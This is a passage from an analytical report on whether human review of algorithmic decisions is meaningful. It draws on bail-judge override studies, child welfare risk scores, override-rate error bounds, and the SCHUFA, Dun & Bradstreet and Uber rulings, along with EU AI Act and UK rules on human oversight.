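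By this calculation, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, showing the complementarity that most laboratory experiments failed to find.

The method depends on the line continuing to 100%, but it usually doesn't have to extend far because many judges released most of the lower-risk defendants. Judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law in this city didn't allow that. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

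### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who were similar on the inputs the algorithm used. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each judge's release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, so the other things they considered were useful. The weaker judges' additional considerations were mostly noise, since these judges did worse than their models.

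Some of that noise was identifiable. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that predict misconduct. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. An earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), found that the weaker judges' overrides widened racial disparities among defendants with the same risk, while the better judges' overrides generally narrowed them.

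This fits the principle, from the section on combining evidence, that a reviewer should adjust the system's estimate only for facts it hasn't already used. The judges' report listed the system's inputs, so judges could easily see which facts it had left out. Most still handled those facts badly, so knowing what the system left out is not enough if the reviewer can't tell how much it matters. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether judges would have done even worse without the list.

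A court can't simply let the best judges override the algorithm and make the others follow it. The estimated share of good judges is fairly stable, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges may also follow a system because doing so protects them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows this using a policy change in Kentucky, where judges already had a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail if the level was low or moderate. The system calculated risk as before, and the recommendation contained no new facts about the defendant.

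Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, although the change should have made no difference if judges cared only about what the system could tell them about risk. Part of the rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. For example, if judges had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in about 39 to 42.

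The effect also appeared among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom a risk score was unnecessary. Lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this account, but judges might also have read the recommendation as official policy on when money bail was appropriate. Either way, they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the case. Explaining the risk level would not address either motive.

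Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention in which release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so that study can't separate the two effects.

### What an override rate can show

Agencies can count overrides without knowing any outcomes, so these rates are often the only available evidence on how people review a system.

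| Recommendation | Source | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release the defendant | Angelova and colleagues | 12% |
| Detain the defendant | Angelova and colleagues | 54% |
| Investigate the family (mandatory flag) | De-Arteaga and colleagues | 34% |
| – flag caused by the software fault | De-Arteaga and colleagues | 43% |
| Investigate the family (mandatory flag) | Cheng and colleagues | 21% |

Published override rates differ even for the same flag in the same county, at 34% and 21%. The two analyses cover different periods and select cases differently, and only the one that found 34% uses the flags workers saw. The bail judges' overall rate of 18% also hides a difference, because they often overrode one recommendation and rarely overrode the other.

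If an agency knows how often the system is wrong, the override rate does put limits on the result. For yes-or-no decisions, with *e* as the system's error rate and *r* as the override rate:

final error rate ≥ |*e* − *r*|

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 1%, at least 9% of the final decisions must be wrong, however well the reviewers choose which cases to override. If they override 30%, at least 20% must be wrong. But if they override 10%, all the final decisions could be right, so the override rate alone isn't enough to tell the best reviewer in the opening section's example from the worst. The same limits apply to a person who approves or rejects actions proposed by an AI agent, if each proposal is either right or wrong.

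A very low override rate shows that review is changing few decisions, but not why. The system may be nearly always right, reviewers may not be checking, or overriding may take too much paperwork. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode more often ended up with worse employees, but among the judges they studied, the good and the bad overrode at similar rates.

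Counting how often people follow a score can also miss its benefits. In the Colorado trial, teams with the score were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it, but the hospital records suggest that the tool helped.

### When agencies stopped using a system

Overriding a wrong prediction does not fix the fault that produced it. In Allegheny County, workers compensated for many wrong scores, but the county kept showing workers such scores for about 16 months. A worker who closed a wrongly flagged report protected one family from an unnecessary investigation, but the next worker saw the same kind of error. If the county had regularly compared the tool's live inputs with the original records, it could have caught the fault without relying on workers to suspect it.

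Cheng and colleagues report that Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed child welfare algorithms after brief trials because they had high error rates and were opaque. Los Angeles County later began introducing a different model with the team that had built Allegheny's.

Allegheny made a narrower change. The first version of its model combined the risk of removal with the risk that someone would report the family again. The designers came to see the risk of another report as a poor measure of harm and dropped it in 2018. Workers interviewed in 2021 gave some of the reasons it was a poor measure, including that some separated parents report each other in retaliation. A test of how well the model predicts new reports would not reveal this problem, because the model might predict retaliatory reports very accurately.

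The city in the bail study temporarily stopped using its algorithm in March 2020 because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews with defendants.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In all these systems, the decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. If a bail judge releases a defendant despite a recommendation to detain, the mistake is visible when the defendant commits a crime, but if the judge jails a defendant despite a recommendation to release, no one can ever show that the decision was wrong. A list of overrides known to have gone badly would therefore contain only lenient ones.

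Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than low-risk defendants released in line with it. This difference doesn't show that judges were wrong to release them, because the algorithm had rated them as riskier. Even a judge who released only the safest of the higher-risk defendants should expect more misconduct than in the low-risk group.

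In child welfare, the decision can also change the outcome. An investigation can make removal more likely, and closing a report may make another report more likely. Cheng and colleagues had to judge the hypothetical policy by what happened after the workers' actual decisions, and they acknowledge that this may have distorted their accuracy figures.

Hospital records are useful because the agency doesn't produce them, and random assignment creates comparable groups. But these methods measure the average effect of a tool or of a judge's overrides, so they can't show whether the team was right about a particular family.

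Reviewers learn from the same incomplete outcomes. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant never finds out that the person would have returned to court, but does hear when a released defendant commits a violent crime. Judges may therefore learn from experience alone to override toward harsher decisions, and an explanation of the current case can't supply the outcomes they never saw.

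## Legal cases and rules on what counts as human review

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether a human review took place, because people's legal rights depend on the answer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. These limits don't apply when staff genuinely review the output, so organisations have a reason to claim that their staff do.

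### A credit score that settled the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

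The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that if a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is already an automated decision, even though a bank makes the final choice.

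The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the details. Without those details, a loan officer at the bank would also have little basis for disagreeing with a low score.

In this ruling, the CJEU relied on how banks generally treat low scores and did not examine what any loan officer had read or thought. This makes the test workable, but it doesn't separate careless loan officers from those who check every file and find that the scores are right. If either group almost never lends to people with low scores, the score would seem to play a determining role. An overall override rate wouldn't settle the matter either, since a bank could often turn down people with good scores and still never approve anyone with a bad one.

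### An explanation that contradicted the result

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing and so could not explain the refusal.

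An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert said it had to give CK her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would test whether the explanation was faithful, because a stated rule that doesn't reproduce other people's scores can't be the rule the system used.

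The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that they can give their view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. It added that a court could accept an explanation of how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

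That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which could show the loan applicant that the false missed payment was worth disputing. A SHAP chart would be less useful because it doesn't show whether correcting the entry would change the decision. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a rationale that is merely plausible.

The agency also has to address the contradiction. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the CJEU held that the right covers any mismatch between the profiling result a person was told and the actual one. A company can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It may still have to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

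The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by an automated decision, so it doesn't directly entitle a reviewer to one. But a lender that can produce an explanation for an applicant could also show it to the loan officer before sending the refusal.

### Token review and no review at Uber

Uber has lost one Dutch case over review that was too thin and, subject to an appeal, another over review that was missing altogether.

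Drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that members of a specialist team had investigated before closing the accounts, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic, or made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

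Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture to count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The later case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for these decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine does little to clarify how much human review is enough.

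Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, as saying that a human should "first" have reviewed the decisions, which suggests that review has to happen before an account is deactivated. A driver who gets an account back after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income from Uber. Where the law allows automated decisions, a right to human intervention afterwards is a safeguard, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one.

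Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has made a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

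The GDPR mostly does not define the reviewer's job. The 2024 EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also have certain powers, but these only partly match the reviewer's four options.

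| Option | What Article 14 provides |
|---|---|
| Accept | No separate power, but the overseer must be able to interpret the output and guard against over-reliance |
| Amend | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output; no mention of correcting an input and rerunning the case |
| Escalate | No general power; for remote biometric identification, two people must usually confirm a match separately |
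| Halt | Power to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, or to decide not to use it in a particular situation |

A lender could meet the requirement that overseers be able to override decisions and still leave a wrongly recorded missed payment on file. Leaving out escalation matters less because an organisation can easily add it, but an overseer who is unsure and has nobody to ask will have to guess.

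*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction between the person and the system. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the result takes a single action at the end. One who can change the disputed entry and rerun the system to see the new score interacts closely with it, and can learn something about it from each case.

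The powers in Article 14 apply as appropriate and proportionate, so one person need not hold all of them. The hospital described at the start could divide them between the radiologist and the clinical lead, but this works only if the radiologist's corrections reach the clinical lead.

The organisation that uses the system has duties too. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) explains that it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Only the employer can make sure that reviewers don't get into trouble for using an override button supplied by the provider.

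Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision that significantly affects them if it was based on the output of certain high-risk systems and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers credit scoring, but generally not software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, such as the hospital's bleed detector. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

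Unlike the right in CK's case, this one also covers decisions that a person made with a system's help. A lender couldn't avoid it by saying that a loan officer made the decision. The lender would have to explain what part the score played, which is hard to do honestly if the loan officer approved every recommendation without reading it. But an explanation of the decision's "main elements" may contain less than a full local explanation, and a lender that buys its scores may not know what produced them.

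Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before the EU revised the timetable. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, says most global companies must comply with the rules on high-risk systems, including human oversight, by December 2027. That date may not apply to the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a separate chapter of the Act, although the right depends on a system counting as high-risk.

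### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK moved away from the EU's approach with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general ban on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. The Act kept tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026, let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

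These safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement in the decision, so an applicant loses them when a loan officer is meaningfully involved, even if the system's advice strongly influenced the result. This rule would be reasonable if human involvement reliably protected applicants as well as the safeguards do, but the experiments on deference give little reason to assume that. Applicants' protection therefore depends heavily on how strictly courts and the regulator interpret "meaningful".

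In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for a strict reading of meaningful human involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's conclusion that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing personally, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

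The committee's standard is hard to meet because a reviewer who sees the output on opening the file will struggle to show that it didn't shape their view. Recording a judgement before seeing the output would provide some evidence, but physicians who did this in the heart-sounds experiment still gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and describes the existing law as "patchy and confused". The report isn't law. The government had two months to respond to it. That deadline has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

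Some American laws are even less specific about what counts as human review. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* cites a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement".

### What an official has to find out first

British public bodies also have a duty that applies whether or not a decision was automated. It comes from a dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools instead of replacing them with comprehensives. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with selecting pupils, so the education secretary thought the council couldn't organise the selection in time and ordered it to go ahead with the comprehensives.

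The House of Lords, then the highest court, considered whether the secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary knew about the teachers' threat, which was real and relevant, but had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that knowing about the threat wasn't enough.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation is in a similar position. The score may accurately report what the system calculated, but the official also needs to know whether the system is suitable and reliable for this decision. Under this argument, the child welfare agency in Douglas County would have to find out which facts the risk score left out, such as criminal records, before its staff relied heavily on the score. How much an agency must find out would depend on the statute and on how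 heavily staff rely on the system.

A reviewer would need information that an explanation of a single prediction often leaves out, such as how often the system is wrong, whether anyone tested it on similar families, and which important facts it never receives.

The duty to gather information has limits. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about that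 system becomes to a rational decision.

None of these court cases involved AI, so Huq's conclusion is a prediction about how judges should reason. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, considers a wider question unsettled, namely whether public bodies may use automated decisions to carry out particular statutory functions.

A review screen that offers too few options can also create a legal problem. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who has the power to choose among several outcomes but introduces a yes-or-no process based on an algorithm's recommendation, and so unlawfully gives up part of that power. A housing officer who can offer a smaller flat, a later date or a payment plan shouldn't have a screen that only allows "accept" or "reject".

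### Four conditions and how to prove them

These sources were written for different purposes, but they largely agree on what a reviewer needs.

| Source | Information | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection guidelines | All relevant data | Able to judge the decision | Can change the decision | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | System's limits and how to read its output | Competence and training | Can override or stop | Only general "support" |
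| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Sufficiently informed | Not specified | Independent view | Not specified |
| Tameside duty | Enough to answer the legal question | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Crick | What the responsible person needs | Understands how the system fails | Permission and practical power | Enough to act |

Of the conditions for human review, time gets the least attention, although it is the easiest to measure. If software flags 600 accounts a day and two people each spend eight hours reviewing them, they have an average of 96 seconds per account. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check only 96 accounts a day, or 16%, regardless of their training or authority.

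An organisation can meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who approve everything. Hennis suggests also checking whether reviewers depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can. Making this a formal target would be risky, because the bail judges often overrode the algorithm and most of them made worse decisions than it would have. A better record would show what the reviewer opened, what they concluded before seeing the output, and why they accepted or changed it. Uber lacked convincing evidence of this kind in the Amsterdam case.

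### Regulators' doubts and the case for keeping review

Some financial regulators question relying so heavily on the human reviewer. Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that overall accountability matters more.

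Crick cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies often expect people to do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems. A bank that adds a reviewer to a bad credit model may wrongly believe it is safer. It may also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, although managers chose the model and set the workload. Making a senior manager answer for the model's overall results puts responsibility on someone who can fix or withdraw it.

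Accountability for overall results doesn't protect each applicant. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. A manager may reasonably consider a 1% error rate excellent, and no dashboard would show that one of those errors came from a wrongly recorded missed payment. Finding and fixing it takes someone who can look at the file, hear from the applicant and correct the record. Similarly, anyone who compared CK's good score with the refusal could see the contradiction, but her case would hardly have changed an average.

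Crick also cites work by Crootof and colleagues on the purposes a person can serve in such a system, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. The experimental evidence mainly weakens the case for relying on reviewers to correct errors, and has much less bearing on whether a suspended driver should have someone to talk to before losing their income.

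The regulators' argument is strongest against people routinely approving every output with no extra information and no time, and much weaker against review by people who can investigate a specific objection. An accountable manager would need the second kind of reviewer anyway, because their corrections are one of the few ways to find out that a system has started to fail.
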